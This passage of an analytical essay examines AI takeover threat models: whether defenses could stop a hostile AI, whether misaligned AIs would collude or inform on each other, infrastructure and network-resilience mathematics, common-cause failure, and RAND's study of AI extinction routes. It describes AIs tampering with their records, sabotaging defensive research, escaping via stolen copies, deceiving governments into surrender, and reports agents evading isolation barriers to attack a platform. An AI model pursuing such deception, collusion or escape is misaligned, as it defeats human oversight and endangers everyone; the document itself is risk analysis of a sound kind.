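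Buterin says the defenses would work only if local authorities that the hostile AI doesn't control run physical security, the AI can't disable all their defenses at once by hacking, and it doesn't control information so thoroughly that nobody prepares. In Clausewitz's terms, he wants to reduce the defenders' connectivity.

He doesn't expect a clean victory for humans. But an AI that already held a powerful position might not attack if the attack had a high chance of even partly failing. This is plausible for Consensus-1, which delays its attack to be more certain of winning. That possibility is less reassuring if the AI expects people to shut it down soon, since it would then have little to lose by attacking.

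Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, accepts that a friendly rival AI backed by a technology company could counter any particular weapon. He doubts such a rival would exist, because he expects the leading companies to have merged with their competitors or driven them out of business. He also thinks a defender six months behind would probably lose, because the stronger AI could find an attack the weaker one hadn't considered, or sabotage its preparations.

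He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of each other. Even then, at least one would need an aligned AI, and he expects that aligning it would put that company more than three months behind. Tom Davidson, an AI researcher who commented on the post, replied that a six-month gap shouldn't matter much if a takeover requires years of building physical infrastructure. This seems right for an attacker that needs factories and robots, but one that relied mainly on software or persuasion might leave the defenders less time.

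Kokotajlo also distinguishes surviving the first strike from winning the war. France might protect its power grid and networks from hacking, but it would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones built in the world's two largest economies. So even if Buterin's defenses stopped a first strike, humanity could still lose a longer war. Kokotajlo concedes that real events would probably be messier than the scenario, and more like a war than a clean strike.

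#### Who would build the defenses

In the same discussion, the AI researcher Abram Demski points out that AIs would be designing the defenses too. If all the best AIs belonged to one hostile coalition, they could fail to develop whatever might stop them, or supply a version that didn't work. Having more AI companies might not solve this, because they would all train their AIs with similar methods and data.

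Davidson thinks people could catch some of this sabotage. Employees could ask their AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects, and ask human experts for a separate list. If the AI had missed a very good idea, that would be evidence against it. Kokotajlo replies that the AI could fund many impressive projects and leave out the few that mattered, and people would disagree about whether this was suspicious. He compares this to the public's trouble judging whether OpenAI does enough to prevent a dangerous concentration of power. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the discussion, answers that pressure from nearly all of civil society and the US government would affect OpenAI. He thinks a company united in suspicion of its AI could likewise put real pressure on it.

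Demski's objection is strong against the version of Buterin's argument in which defenses improve automatically as AI does. It is much weaker if even one capable AI is trustworthy and people can tell which one. Buterin thinks defense is unrealistic if one developer gets very far ahead. He wants AI capabilities to spread widely enough to keep a balance of power, without speeding up the most advanced AI.

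### Whether misaligned AIs would side with each other

Finnveden expects several misaligned AIs to cooperate against humanity and divide the gains. Gatlen, in *AI 2027 Response*, thinks a deal like the one in the *AI 2027* scenario would be much harder. DeepCent's AI is weaker, so it would struggle to check whether Agent-5 was cheating when they designed their successor. The two AIs would also have to combine their values, which neither could easily extract from its own workings. Going by intuition, he gives a 90 percent chance that transferring Agent-5's values accurately would take more than a year, and human overseers might become suspicious in the meantime.

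He suggests that the AIs might prefer a lottery. Suppose a fight had a 50 percent chance of destroying both, a 40 percent chance of leaving Agent-5 in control, and a 10 percent chance of leaving DeepCent's AI in control. They could instead agree to delete one of them at random, with an 80 percent chance that Agent-5 survives and a 20 percent chance that its rival does. This would double each AI's chance of ending up in control. But Fearon's commitment problem applies to AIs as well because, as Gatlen says, there would be nobody stronger than both to make the loser accept its deletion.

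Davidson asks why an AI wouldn't make a deal with humans instead. A single AI that changed sides could expose all the others. If five misaligned AIs each had an independent 20 percent chance of informing on the others, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 percent. But their decisions might not be independent if their developers had trained them in similar ways.

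Humans can also offer contracts that courts will enforce, while AIs plotting a takeover would be breaking the law and lying to their makers, which gives the AIs less reason to trust each other. Davidson compares such AIs to revolutionaries who turn on one another after winning. He adds that humans might win over an AI with modest wants with a small offer.

Another commenter imagines three AIs that could split the future equally, and humans who offer one of them 80 percent to defeat the other two. If that AI were certain of getting its third, it should accept the offer only if it thought the chance that humans would keep their promise was above 42 percent. Finnveden doubts that people would credibly offer so much. He also thinks the AIs could arrange for each to keep some bargaining power after a takeover, without having to trust the others' promises. He expects that once AIs were capable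 enough, people would be unable to judge which one was telling the truth about the others.

AI agents have already shown that they can cooperate without permission. In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents got around the barriers meant to keep them apart, and about 700 joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an account from the research groups METR and Redwood Research. The agents all came from one developer, so the incident doesn't settle whether AIs from rival developers would cooperate.

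### Several companies near the front

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a race with more competitors. OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind it, and they merge under the name of one of them, Elaris Labs. Elaris's AI, Elara-3, seems to be much better aligned than OpenBrain's Agent-4.

This time an AI does come to people's aid. The US government has the two AIs test each other, and Elara-3 grows more confident that Agent-4 is working against humans. But Agent-4 has tampered with its own records and casts suspicion on Elara-3, so the human scientists find the results ambiguous. The president shuts Agent-4 down anyway, because he won't run an AI that is more likely than not to be misaligned.

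He is too late to isolate Agent-4, which has already let Chinese hackers steal a copy and has joined forces with DeepCent's AI. It then releases copies of itself across the internet and contacts leaders in several dozen countries. It tells them that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance, and offers to help them catch up. This scenario from AI Futures Project is not evidence that AIs would behave this way. But the offer resembles the Company's to Hyderabad, and a government that feared its neighbors more than it feared an AI might well accept.

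## Compute and communications as a possible center

States that wanted to unite against an AI would have to talk to each other over networks that the AI could also use. Those networks, and the data centers they connect, are the best candidate for a center of gravity in a world with nearly two hundred governments. Most armies, banks and hospitals now depend on them.

### The case for infrastructure

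Computing and communications may now hold together countries that have no common ruler, much as one ruler's orders held the Inca provinces together. The United States and China have rival governments and separate armies, but their computers use the same Internet protocols, and their chip factories use machines from many of the same suppliers. Vermeer's 2025 paper for the research organization RAND, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, lists industrial control, finance, public safety, traffic control and the military among the functions that depend on the Internet.

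An attack that stopped computing and communications worldwide would hit every country on the same day, which no army could do. Governments would struggle to give orders or pay anyone. Shops in large cities hold only a few days' food and reorder it by computer, so people would soon go hungry. Repairs might take a very long time, because engineers would need working networks to order parts and organize the work. If all this is right, humanity is as brittle as the Inca empire was, despite having many governments.

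The concentration of the industry supports this argument.

| Infrastructure | How concentrated it is |
|---|---|
| Cloud services (computing that customers rent) | Amazon, Microsoft and Google had just over 60 percent of the world market in 2025 |
| Advanced chips | One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes roughly 90 percent of the most advanced ones |
| AI computing capacity | The United States had about 75 percent and China about 15 percent in early 2025 |
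| Submarine cables | More than 600 active or planned cables carry over 99 percent of Internet traffic between continents |

The cloud shares are estimates by Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, and the cable figures are Vermeer's. The research group Epoch AI estimated the shares of AI capacity from the supercomputers it could identify, which it thought made up only 10 to 20 percent of the world total.

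These figures describe rather different weaknesses. Market share measures sales. The big cloud companies spread their data centers over dozens of regions, so no single physical strike could reach them all, though a fault in a company's own control software might affect all of that company's data centers.

Chip-making is the most concentrated industry in the table, but losing the factories would not stop any computer already running. A shortage would grow over several years as old chips wore out. This concentration is therefore mainly a reason to expect a slow recovery from some other blow.

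### How much a network can lose

Network theory can make the question more exact. A network consists of nodes, such as computers or power stations, and the links between them. If it loses a few nodes, most of the others can usually still reach each other, but if losses pass a certain threshold, only small fragments remain connected.

Cohen, Erez and colleagues, in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, worked out this threshold for random losses. Imagine following a link to the node at its other end. You can only go further if that node has at least one more link. A large connected cluster therefore exists only if the nodes you reach in this way have at least two links on average. You are more likely to arrive at a node with many links, so the right average is

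κ = ⟨k²⟩ / ⟨k⟩

where k is a node's number of links and the brackets mean the average over all nodes. If a random share f of the nodes fails, the survivors lose about the same share of their links, and κ falls to κ(1 − f) + f. The network breaks up when this reaches 2, which happens at

f = 1 − 1/(κ − 1)

If links between nodes are placed at random, κ is the average number of links per node plus one. With an average of four links per node, κ is 5, and the network breaks up after losing 75 percent of its nodes. *Network resilience* (2020), a review of the field, gives an equivalent formula for this fraction in such networks, 1 − 1/⟨k⟩, where ⟨k⟩ is the average number of links per node.

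A few hubs, nodes with far more links than most, can raise the threshold even if the average stays the same. The first and last networks in this table are invented for comparison.

| Network with an average of four links | Average of k² | κ | Random loss at which it breaks up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every node has four links | 16 | 4 | 67% |
| Chance decides the links | 20 | 5 | 75% |
| 90% of nodes have two links, 10% have 22 | 52 | 13 | 92% |

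Hubs help because a random accident will usually miss them. Cohen and colleagues believed that the Internet had many nodes with one or two links and a few with an enormous number. For such a network with a million nodes, they estimated κ at about 100, which puts the threshold at about 99 percent.

But a network can avoid breaking up in this technical sense and still be useless to most people. *Parameters Affecting the Resilience of Scale-Free Networks to Random Failures*, by Link, LaViolette and colleagues, examined Internet-like networks in which many nodes have only one link. After a random loss of half the nodes, only about 25 percent of the survivors, or about one in eight of the original nodes, were still in the main cluster. The main cluster disappeared once about 90 percent of the nodes had failed. A random network with four links per node would keep about 80 percent of its survivors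 together after losing half its nodes.

### Whether the Internet depends on hubs

An intelligent attacker wouldn't choose its targets at random. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), Albert, Jeong and Barabási simulated an attacker that removes the most connected node first, then the next most connected, from a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes and 12,200 links. Removing 2.5 percent of the nodes at random had no effect on the average distance between the others. Removing the same share, starting with the most connected, more than tripled that distance, and the network broke into fragments when about 3 percent of the nodes, fewer than 200, had been removed.

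Cohen's group then studied the same kind of attack mathematically in *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack*, and also found that networks with hubs are very sensitive to the sabotage of a small share of their nodes.

The 3 percent figure needs some caution. Albert and colleagues also simulated a random network with four links per node, which broke up after losing about 28 percent of its nodes, with little difference between random and targeted removal. But the formula gives 75 percent for random loss in that network. The 28 and 75 percent figures can't both be right, so the team's exact thresholds are less reliable than the general contrast between accidents and attacks.

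Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005) raised a more basic objection in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*, arguing that engineers don't build the Internet around hubs. A router, the machine that passes traffic from one link to another, can handle only a limited amount of data per second, so it can have many slow links or a few fast ones. Long-distance links are expensive, so companies combine traffic from many users onto a small number of very fast lines. The routers with many links are therefore at the edges, where they connect local users, and losing one cuts off only those users.

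Doyle and colleagues compared two model networks whose nodes had exactly the same numbers of links. One had its best-connected nodes at the center, while the other had them at the edges, as in the real Internet. The second could carry more than 100 times as much traffic, and even after heavy damage it carried more than the first did intact. They concluded that the real Internet would not split into separate pieces "unless massive losses occurred".

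This is a strong argument against a physical center, but it doesn't fully rebut Albert and colleagues. Each node on their map was a whole network run by one organization, such as an Internet provider, while Doyle and colleagues studied individual routers. A bad instruction from an organization's own control system can disable all of its routers at once, wherever they are, whereas a bomb destroys only those in one place. Both papers also predate most cloud computing, and a data center can fail even when many routes to it still work.

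Doyle and colleagues did think the Internet was fragile in a different way. Its designers expected parts to disappear and made the rest route around them, but they did much less to protect it against parts that stay connected and misbehave, such as computers hijacked to spread a virus. An AI attacker would be well suited to exploiting this weakness.

### Failures that spread from one network to another

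Infrastructure also has connections that a map of the Internet leaves out. Power stations need communications for their controls, and communications need electricity. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) studied two networks in which each node depends on one node in the other.

Suppose some power stations fail. The computers that depended on them stop, which cuts other computers off from the main cluster. In the model, a node that loses contact with the main cluster also stops working. The power stations that depended on those computers then fail too, and failures keep spreading between power stations and computers until the remaining nodes can keep each other running or none are left.

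Two random networks collapse completely if the share of nodes surviving the initial loss falls below 2.4554 divided by the average number of links per node. With four links per node, that threshold is 61 percent, so losing more than about 39 percent of the nodes is enough, compared with 75 percent for a single network. The collapse is also sudden. Just before the threshold, about 31 percent of the nodes still work, and a slightly larger loss leaves practically none. Another review, *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), explains that a single network shrinks gradually instead.

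| Initial random loss, four links per node | One random network | Two that depend on each other |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Most survivors stay connected | Much of both still works |
| 50% | About 80% of survivors stay connected | Both collapse |
| 75% | Breaks up | Both collapse |

Hubs protect a single network against accidents, but they make this kind of failure more likely when two networks depend on each other, because a hub in one may depend on a poorly connected node in the other and fail along with it.

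Buldyrev and colleagues provide the best theoretical argument for treating infrastructure as a center, because a cascade carries the force of a blow from part to part, as Clausewitz required. But in their model, every node stops the moment it loses its one partner, and nobody repairs anything while the failure spreads. Real data centers have generators, telephone exchanges have batteries, and power companies can send people to work the switches by hand.

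The physical connections also cover only limited areas. On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity within seconds. Mobile networks then failed in many places as their batteries ran down, which is roughly what one would expect from the model. But the blackout barely affected the rest of Europe, because the lines to France disconnected automatically. France and Morocco supplied power to help restart the Spanish grid, and nearly everyone had electricity again by the next morning. No electrical grid covers the whole world, so a worldwide blackout would need a separate cause on every continent.

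### Outages in peacetime

Cloud services do cross borders, and several of the largest failed in 2025.

| Service and date | Some of what stopped | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, 12 June | Google's office software, music streaming, other companies' applications | Under 8 hours |
| Amazon, 20 October | Messaging, games, some British banking and government websites | About 15 hours |
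| Microsoft, 29 October | Office software, games, airline check-in | More than 8 hours |
| Cloudflare, 18 November | Access to many websites, including X and ChatGPT | About 3 hours for most traffic, 6 for all |

In each case, the company's own software or staff caused the failure. Amazon's outage started in one region but affected users on several continents, because services elsewhere relied on that region, which their customers may not have known. Electricity, telephones and hospitals mostly kept working, and customers of other cloud companies often noticed nothing.

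All four companies could fix the problem quickly because their buildings and machines were intact and nobody was trying to stop the repairs. An AI inside a company's control systems could keep undoing the engineers' work, so an attack would probably do more harm than these outages did. The outages are better evidence of how far a failure can spread than of how long it would last.

How much disruption a broken undersea cable causes depends on whether traffic has another route. Ships' anchors and fishing gear cause most of the 150 to 200 cable faults a year, and few people notice because traffic moves to another cable. When several cables in the Red Sea broke in September 2025, Microsoft rerouted its cloud traffic and warned customers of delays, but its services stayed up. Tonga had only one international cable when a volcanic eruption broke it in January 2022, and the country waited about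 five weeks for a repair ship to restore the connection.

Crews that repair undersea cables need permission to work in a country's waters and reasonable confidence that they won't be attacked. One of the cables that broke in the Red Sea in February 2024, during the Houthi attacks on shipping, did not return to service until July. Repairs would take even longer after an attack on many cables at once, because the world has only a few dozen repair ships.

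### Data centers in the wars of 2026

The first large test of what happens when an enemy attacks cloud infrastructure came in March 2026, when Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and another strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, power cuts, and water damage from firefighting in a statement reproduced in The Indian Express' *Iran strikes AWS infra*. Nearly 60 of its online services went down, according to TechTarget's *Middle East AWS attack highlights data center vulnerabilities*.

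Six months later, Amazon was still "unable to restore access to the resources and data" that existed only at two of the sites, Mint's *Decoded* (2026) reports. Some of the data may be gone for good. But most customers had used backups or data they could still reach to resume work in other regions long before anyone could repair the buildings.

Russia and Ukraine attacked each other's data centers that autumn. Russian strikes disrupted the Internet and television in Ukraine. Between 8 and 18 October, Ukrainian drones hit five data centers in Russia. Three belonged to Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine as well as maps, payments, taxis and cloud services. The others served Sberbank, the country's biggest bank, and the social network VKontakte.

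The New Indian Express' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* describes lasting disruption to banking, online shopping, navigation and taxis. Some commercial courts postponed hearings because they couldn't reach their databases. Yandex had practiced for the loss of one of its six data centers, but it lost three within four days. Most of the experts in the article expected repairs to take months or years.

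Services came back much sooner than that. Yandex said it restored most of its important cloud services within days by moving them to its other data centers, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Ukraine tấn công các trung tâm dữ liệu Nga* (2026). A senior figure at Sberbank said the strike on its site hadn't affected its operations, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers disrupt services in Russia*. The same article cites the researcher Oleg Shakirov, who warned that nobody outside knows how bad the damage is. He noted that two data centers were still offline and that sanctions make it hard to import replacements. Both companies have an interest in sounding calm. Mint describes the Sberbank site as still under construction, which would explain why the bank could manage without it.

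Russia's AI research may have suffered more than its everyday services. The Yandex sites housed the company's three supercomputers, which used American chips that Russia can no longer easily buy. Payment systems can move to spare machines in another city, but Yandex probably has no spare supercomputers. Mint still considers the long-term effect on Russian AI uncertain.

Ukraine was better prepared than Russia, partly because it had allies that could help. América TeVé's *Ataques de Ucrania a centros de datos rusos interrumpen servicios* reports that Ukraine keeps critical data on servers in allied European countries. Russia requires companies to store their data inside the country, which put more of it within reach of Ukrainian drones. Much of Ukraine's government and business runs on Amazon's cloud and can move its systems to another country if necessary, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian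 drones hit Russian data centers, disrupting Russian apps and services*. Russia's allies have little comparable capacity.

In the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine, recovery depended on computers elsewhere that the attacker hadn't hit. An attacker striking worldwide would try to leave no such computers working. The 2026 strikes are good evidence that damage to data centers doesn't end a war between states, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if data centers failed everywhere.

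### How hard a worldwide shutdown would be

Vermeer examined whether the United States could shut down the whole Internet in an emergency. He found few, if any, true central points of failure. Besides the submarine cables, the Internet has more than 1,000 exchange points, where separate networks pass traffic to each other. Large companies also have private connections that bypass the exchanges, and satellites can carry some traffic without cables. He thinks it would be impossible to physically disconnect all of this within any useful time.

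A partial shutdown would be easier, because traffic is much more concentrated than connections. Vermeer thinks losing a small share of the exchanges and cables could disrupt most Internet traffic and might cut off whole regions. But slower routes would remain, and nobody could be sure of closing them all unless many governments and companies cooperated.

Vermeer was asking about a government, and an AI might face different obstacles. It wouldn't need anyone's agreement if it had already broken into the systems that run the networks. Causing confusion might also be enough for the AI, whereas the government needed to stop a clever opponent from communicating at all. His conclusion therefore applies fully to a complete shutdown, but only partly to an attack that left most people offline for a few weeks.

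Most people would have no good substitute for the internet. Schneier on Security's *Deliberate Internet Shutdowns* (2025) describes what people have tried when governments cut them off, including satellite terminals, foreign SIM cards near borders, and networks that pass messages directly between devices. These work to varying degrees for people with technical skills. Everyone else loses contact, and in a war zone people also find it harder to get aid or learn which roads are safe.

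Losing contact does not necessarily make people give up, however. Egypt's government cut off nearly all Internet access for five days from late January 2011, during mass protests, and stopped mobile phone service for part of that time. The protests grew, and President Mubarak resigned on 11 February. Some Egyptians may have gone out because they could no longer follow events from home.

Armies have more alternative means of communication than civilians do. In February 2022, about an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine, a cyberattack disabled thousands of satellite modems, some of which the Ukrainian armed forces relied on. This is about as close as anyone has come to opening a war with an attack on communications. Ukrainian units used telephones, radios and whatever else they had, and new satellite terminals started arriving within days.

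### The attacker's own dependence

Unlike Iran and Ukraine, an AI would be attacking the infrastructure that keeps it running. If its copies were spread evenly across the world's data centers and it destroyed 40 percent of the centers, it would lose 40 percent of its copies and have trouble coordinating the rest. If it destroyed the power grid, the remaining copies would stop when the backup generators ran out of fuel.

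The AI would also need people after their resistance ended, to replace failed chips and repair leaking cooling systems. If 10 percent of its chips failed every year and it couldn't get new ones, it would lose half of them in less than seven years. Making new chips takes factories with thousands of suppliers in many countries, and an attack that crippled humanity would probably cripple most of those suppliers too.

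The AI could solve this by first building its own power stations, factories and robots, much as Consensus-1 does in *AI 2027*. But an AI with a self-sufficient economy would already have gained most of its power, so destroying everyone else's infrastructure would finish a takeover that was well advanced.

The AI might instead try to destroy only the infrastructure that people use and leave its own intact. This would be hard because its data centers would draw power from the same grids as nearby cities. The data centers that still worked would also be the obvious places to look for it. The AI could still attack if its goal didn't require it to survive, or if it expected people to shut it down within days.

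Controlling the infrastructure looks much more useful to an AI than destroying it. An AI inside the networks could read messages, cut off particular people, and forge orders from commanders. It could also coerce a city by threatening to turn off the electricity, a threat that works only while the electricity is on. After a total collapse, the AI would have nothing to offer in return for surrender, and leaders who wanted to surrender would be unable to tell their troops.

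An AI that controlled communications could also make each government feel as isolated as Winkelman was in 1940. If it could convince every government that the others had given in, it might get several to surrender without defeating any of them. This deception could become easier as governments hand over more decisions to AI systems.

People would still have physical access to the machines. A company that discovered an AI in its systems could disconnect them, and a government could cut power to a data center. The difficulty is that they would be imposing the outage on themselves. Suppose that shutting down a country's data centers would cost it 20, on a scale where losing control permanently costs 100. It should shut them down if it thinks this would reduce the chance of losing control by more than 20 percentage points. Early in a conflict, when the evidence was ambiguous, few governments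 would be that sure. (These numbers are only illustrative.)

The same dependence suggests that compute is closer to being the AI's center of gravity than humanity's, since an AI stops running as soon as it loses its computers, while people lived without any until the 1940s. Even so, that center might be hard to strike. After the October strikes on Yandex, some people claimed that automated accounts spreading Russian propaganda had disappeared. According to Tom's Hardware, the network company Cloudflare found that the bot traffic had just moved to other hosts. An advanced AI needs far more computing power than a bot, but it can usually run on much less than training it required. Destroying the biggest data centers might therefore stop an AI from improving long before it stopped every copy from running.

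### A center or an important capability

The evidence so far suggests that infrastructure is an important capability but fails Echevarria's test for a center of gravity. States have continued to fight after losing satellite links, data centers and much of their electricity.

Germany depended on fuel in a similar way in 1944. Allied bombing cut German production of aviation fuel by more than 90 percent between April and September. The air force could hardly train pilots or fly, but the war in Europe lasted until the following May. Losing a capability like this makes an army much easier to defeat but doesn't end the war by itself.

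An AI could probably do more damage to infrastructure than the Allies did, and faster. If computing and electricity failed everywhere for many months, hunger and disease could kill very large numbers of people, and some governments would collapse. Survivors might be too busy finding food to fight anyone. That could be enough for an AI with robots or human allies ready to take over, but an AI without them would mostly produce a ruined world that neither it nor anyone else controlled.

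This judgment is fairly uncertain, because nobody has seen a worldwide failure last longer than a few hours. Also, in Buldyrev's model, systems can seem to be working until just before they collapse, so a country that has survived losing a fifth of its infrastructure might not survive losing two fifths.

Infrastructure could also become more like a center if armed forces came to depend on the same few providers. Ukraine's army already relies heavily on Starlink, a satellite Internet service owned by one American company. On 24 July 2025, a failure in the company's own software took Starlink down worldwide for about two and a half hours. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces reported that it had stopped working along the entire front. Some units had to fight without live video from their drones.

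## Weaknesses that everyone shares

The Ukrainian units all relied on Starlink, so its failure affected them all directly instead of spreading from one unit to the next.

An opponent with no center of gravity could lose in much the same way as one that has one, if all its parts share a weakness. Clausewitz expected the force of a blow to pass through the connections between an enemy's parts, which is why a scattered enemy seems safe from it. An attacker who finds a shared weakness doesn't need those connections, because he can hit each part directly. The peoples of the Americas had no common ruler in 1519, and many had never heard of one another, but none had any immunity to European diseases such as smallpox. An epidemic reached the Inca empire years before Pizarro did. A shared weakness doesn't guarantee a collapse, since the Mapuche suffered epidemics too and kept fighting.

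### Common-cause failure

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when many separate units fail at once because they share a weakness. Suppose a factory has ten pumps, any one of which can keep it from flooding, and each has a 10 percent chance of failing in a storm. If they fail independently, the chance of losing all ten is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion.

Now suppose that a tenth of each pump's risk comes from something that would stop all of them, such as a faulty part from the same supplier. This shared cause has a 1 percent chance of striking, and each pump also has a separate risk of about 9 percent. The chance that all ten fail is then

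0.01 + 0.99 × 0.09^10 ≈ 0.01

or about one in a hundred. Each pump is practically as reliable as before, but losing all of them has become a hundred million times as likely. Buying more pumps barely helps, because the shared cause would stop the new ones too.

| Number of units | Chance that all fail if independent | Chance that all fail if a tenth of the risk is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 55 |
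| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 93 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | About 1 in 100 |
| 193 | 1 in 10^193 | About 1 in 100 |

The shared cause is also easy to miss. An inspector who tested one pump at a time would find the same failure rate whether or not the pumps shared a cause of failure, and might keep believing that the chance of all ten failing together was one in ten billion until they all failed.

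By the same reasoning, having many states protects people only against causes of surrender that the states don't share. In the earlier illustration, each of the nine nuclear-armed states had an 80 percent chance of giving up, so all nine would give up about 13 percent of the time if their chances were independent. If half of that 80 percent came from a shared cause, all nine would give up about 42 percent of the time. For all 193 members of the United Nations, the figure would still be about 40 percent, while independence would make a general surrender practically impossible.

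AI could itself become a shared cause of failure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) warns that failures may become correlated if essential institutions depend on the same models, infrastructure or ways of making decisions. It adds that this alone doesn't establish that a catastrophe would follow.

### The CrowdStrike failure

The best-measured example is the software update that crashed millions of Windows computers on 19 July 2024. It came from CrowdStrike, an American company that sells a program that watches computers for signs of hacking. Part of the program runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. The update was one of the small ones CrowdStrike frequently sends out to describe new kinds of attack.

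A small mistake caused the crash. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the update format allowed for 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. Earlier updates had accepted any value for the 21st, so the program never had to look for it, and the company's tests didn't make it do so either. The new update was the first to require a particular value, so the program tried to read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

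CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, by the timeline in its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The update had already affected about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). These were less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organizations that run critical services. TechTarget describes halted airline services and disruption at healthcare organizations and government agencies that continued into the following week.

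Withdrawing the update did not fix computers that had already crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97 percent of the company's Windows sensors were back online by 24 July and about 99 percent by 29 July, which is within the normal variation from week to week. These figures include any sensors on computers that never crashed, so the computers that did crash probably recovered a little more slowly than the figures suggest. The faulty update was live for 78 minutes, and recovery took about ten days, with hundreds of Microsoft's engineers helping and nobody trying to stop the repairs.

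The update spread quickly over the Internet to every continent, so distance protected nobody. Differences between computers did help, because the update spared Mac and Linux machines, Windows machines that were offline during those 78 minutes, and everyone who had bought security software from another company.

CrowdStrike has since begun sending such updates to a small group of computers first and giving customers more control over when they receive them. It had already taken these precautions with its larger releases, which customers could choose to run one or two versions late, but the small updates bypassed them. In two of the cloud outages of 2025, Google and Cloudflare had similarly each sent faulty data to servers around the world, which crashed the software that read it.

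A deliberate attack could be much worse than CrowdStrike's mistake, because the attacker wouldn't withdraw it and could interfere with repairs. But disabling nearly every computer in the world would be harder, because the attacker would need separate flaws in several operating systems and many other products, and would have to use them all before defenders reacted to the first. An AI might find flaws faster than any human team, though defenders with AI could also find and fix many of them. The 2024 failure shows that one error can disrupt organizations all over the world within an hour or two, but it is much weaker evidence that one error could disable everyone.

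### RAND's extinction study

People's bodies also share weaknesses, and these are harder to fix than flaws in software. In May 2025 Vermeer and two RAND colleagues, Lathrop and Moon, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which examines whether an AI could use such weaknesses to kill everyone. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed.

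In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer describes how the team then tried to prove itself wrong. It worked out how an AI might exploit three dangers that people often regard as existential (nuclear war, disease and climate change). It ignored whether an AI would want to, and didn't count the collapse of society as a success for the AI.

*Extinction of the human species*, an academic review of possible causes, explains that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across very different environments and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. People would also have to fail to learn about the threat and respond in time.

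#### Nuclear weapons

The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Vermeer argues that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. People live in too many places for the explosions to reach them all. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all farmland.

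#### Disease

Disease was harder to dismiss. Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. He thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. A disease would have to kill 99.99995 percent of eight billion people to leave only 4,000.

The team nevertheless concluded that it couldn't rule out extinction by a deliberately caused pandemic. The main obstacle it identified was isolated communities. Some people would cut themselves off once they understood the danger, and the AI would have to find another way to reach them. If a disease killed everyone it reached but missed one person in a hundred, about 80 million people would survive.

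#### Climate

Vermeer doesn't think ordinary climate change could kill everyone either, even if an AI accelerated it, because people could move to cooler places, even the poles. But industry can make gases that warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does, and the team concluded that releasing enough of them could leave nowhere habitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team calling this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The team was unsure what part AI would play in it.

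This is the clearest common cause of the three. People can live far from a bomb or hide from an infection, but everyone depends on the same atmosphere. It would also be the hardest attack to complete in one strike, because the AI would have to organize large-scale manufacturing and hide it from international monitoring.

#### Combinations

The team examined the three dangers mainly one at a time, but it acknowledged that a capable attacker might combine them and that a small surviving population would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Leaving 800,000 people alive might therefore only postpone extinction. Both points make the hypothesis look weaker than Vermeer's illustration alone suggests.

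### What the AI would need

The team identified four things an AI would need to cause extinction, and Vermeer says the attempt would fail if any were missing. The right-hand column below applies the same list to takeover, which the team did not set out to study.

| Needed for extinction | Needed for takeover? |
|---|---|
| The objective of causing extinction | No, only the objective of lasting control |
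| Control over key physical systems | Some, or people willing to operate them for it |
| The ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions | Probably, unless it is strong enough to act openly |
| The ability to keep going without people | No, if enough people stay alive and work for it |

The last requirement is the hardest for present AI to meet. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* explains that an AI would have to keep acting after society began to collapse, while the people who run its power stations and data centers were dying. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, records an optimist who expects AI to become superintelligent before it can sustain itself. If such an AI destroyed civilization, some humans would outlive it.

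This is a good argument until robots can do the work, but an AI's need for workers gives little protection against takeover, because the AI would have a reason to keep people alive under its control.

Three of the four requirements are abilities, and the same progress in AI could supply all three, so the requirements aren't independent barriers. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI had a 10 percent chance of acquiring each ability. If those chances were independent, the chance of acquiring all three would be one in a thousand, but if a tenth of each chance came from a shared cause, such as a general jump in intelligence, it would be about one in 93. The fourth requirement, the objective of killing everyone, is more separate, because becoming more capable doesn't by itself give an AI that objective. Vermeer doesn't multiply any such numbers. He thinks it plausible that someone could create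 an AI that met all four requirements, perhaps without intending to.

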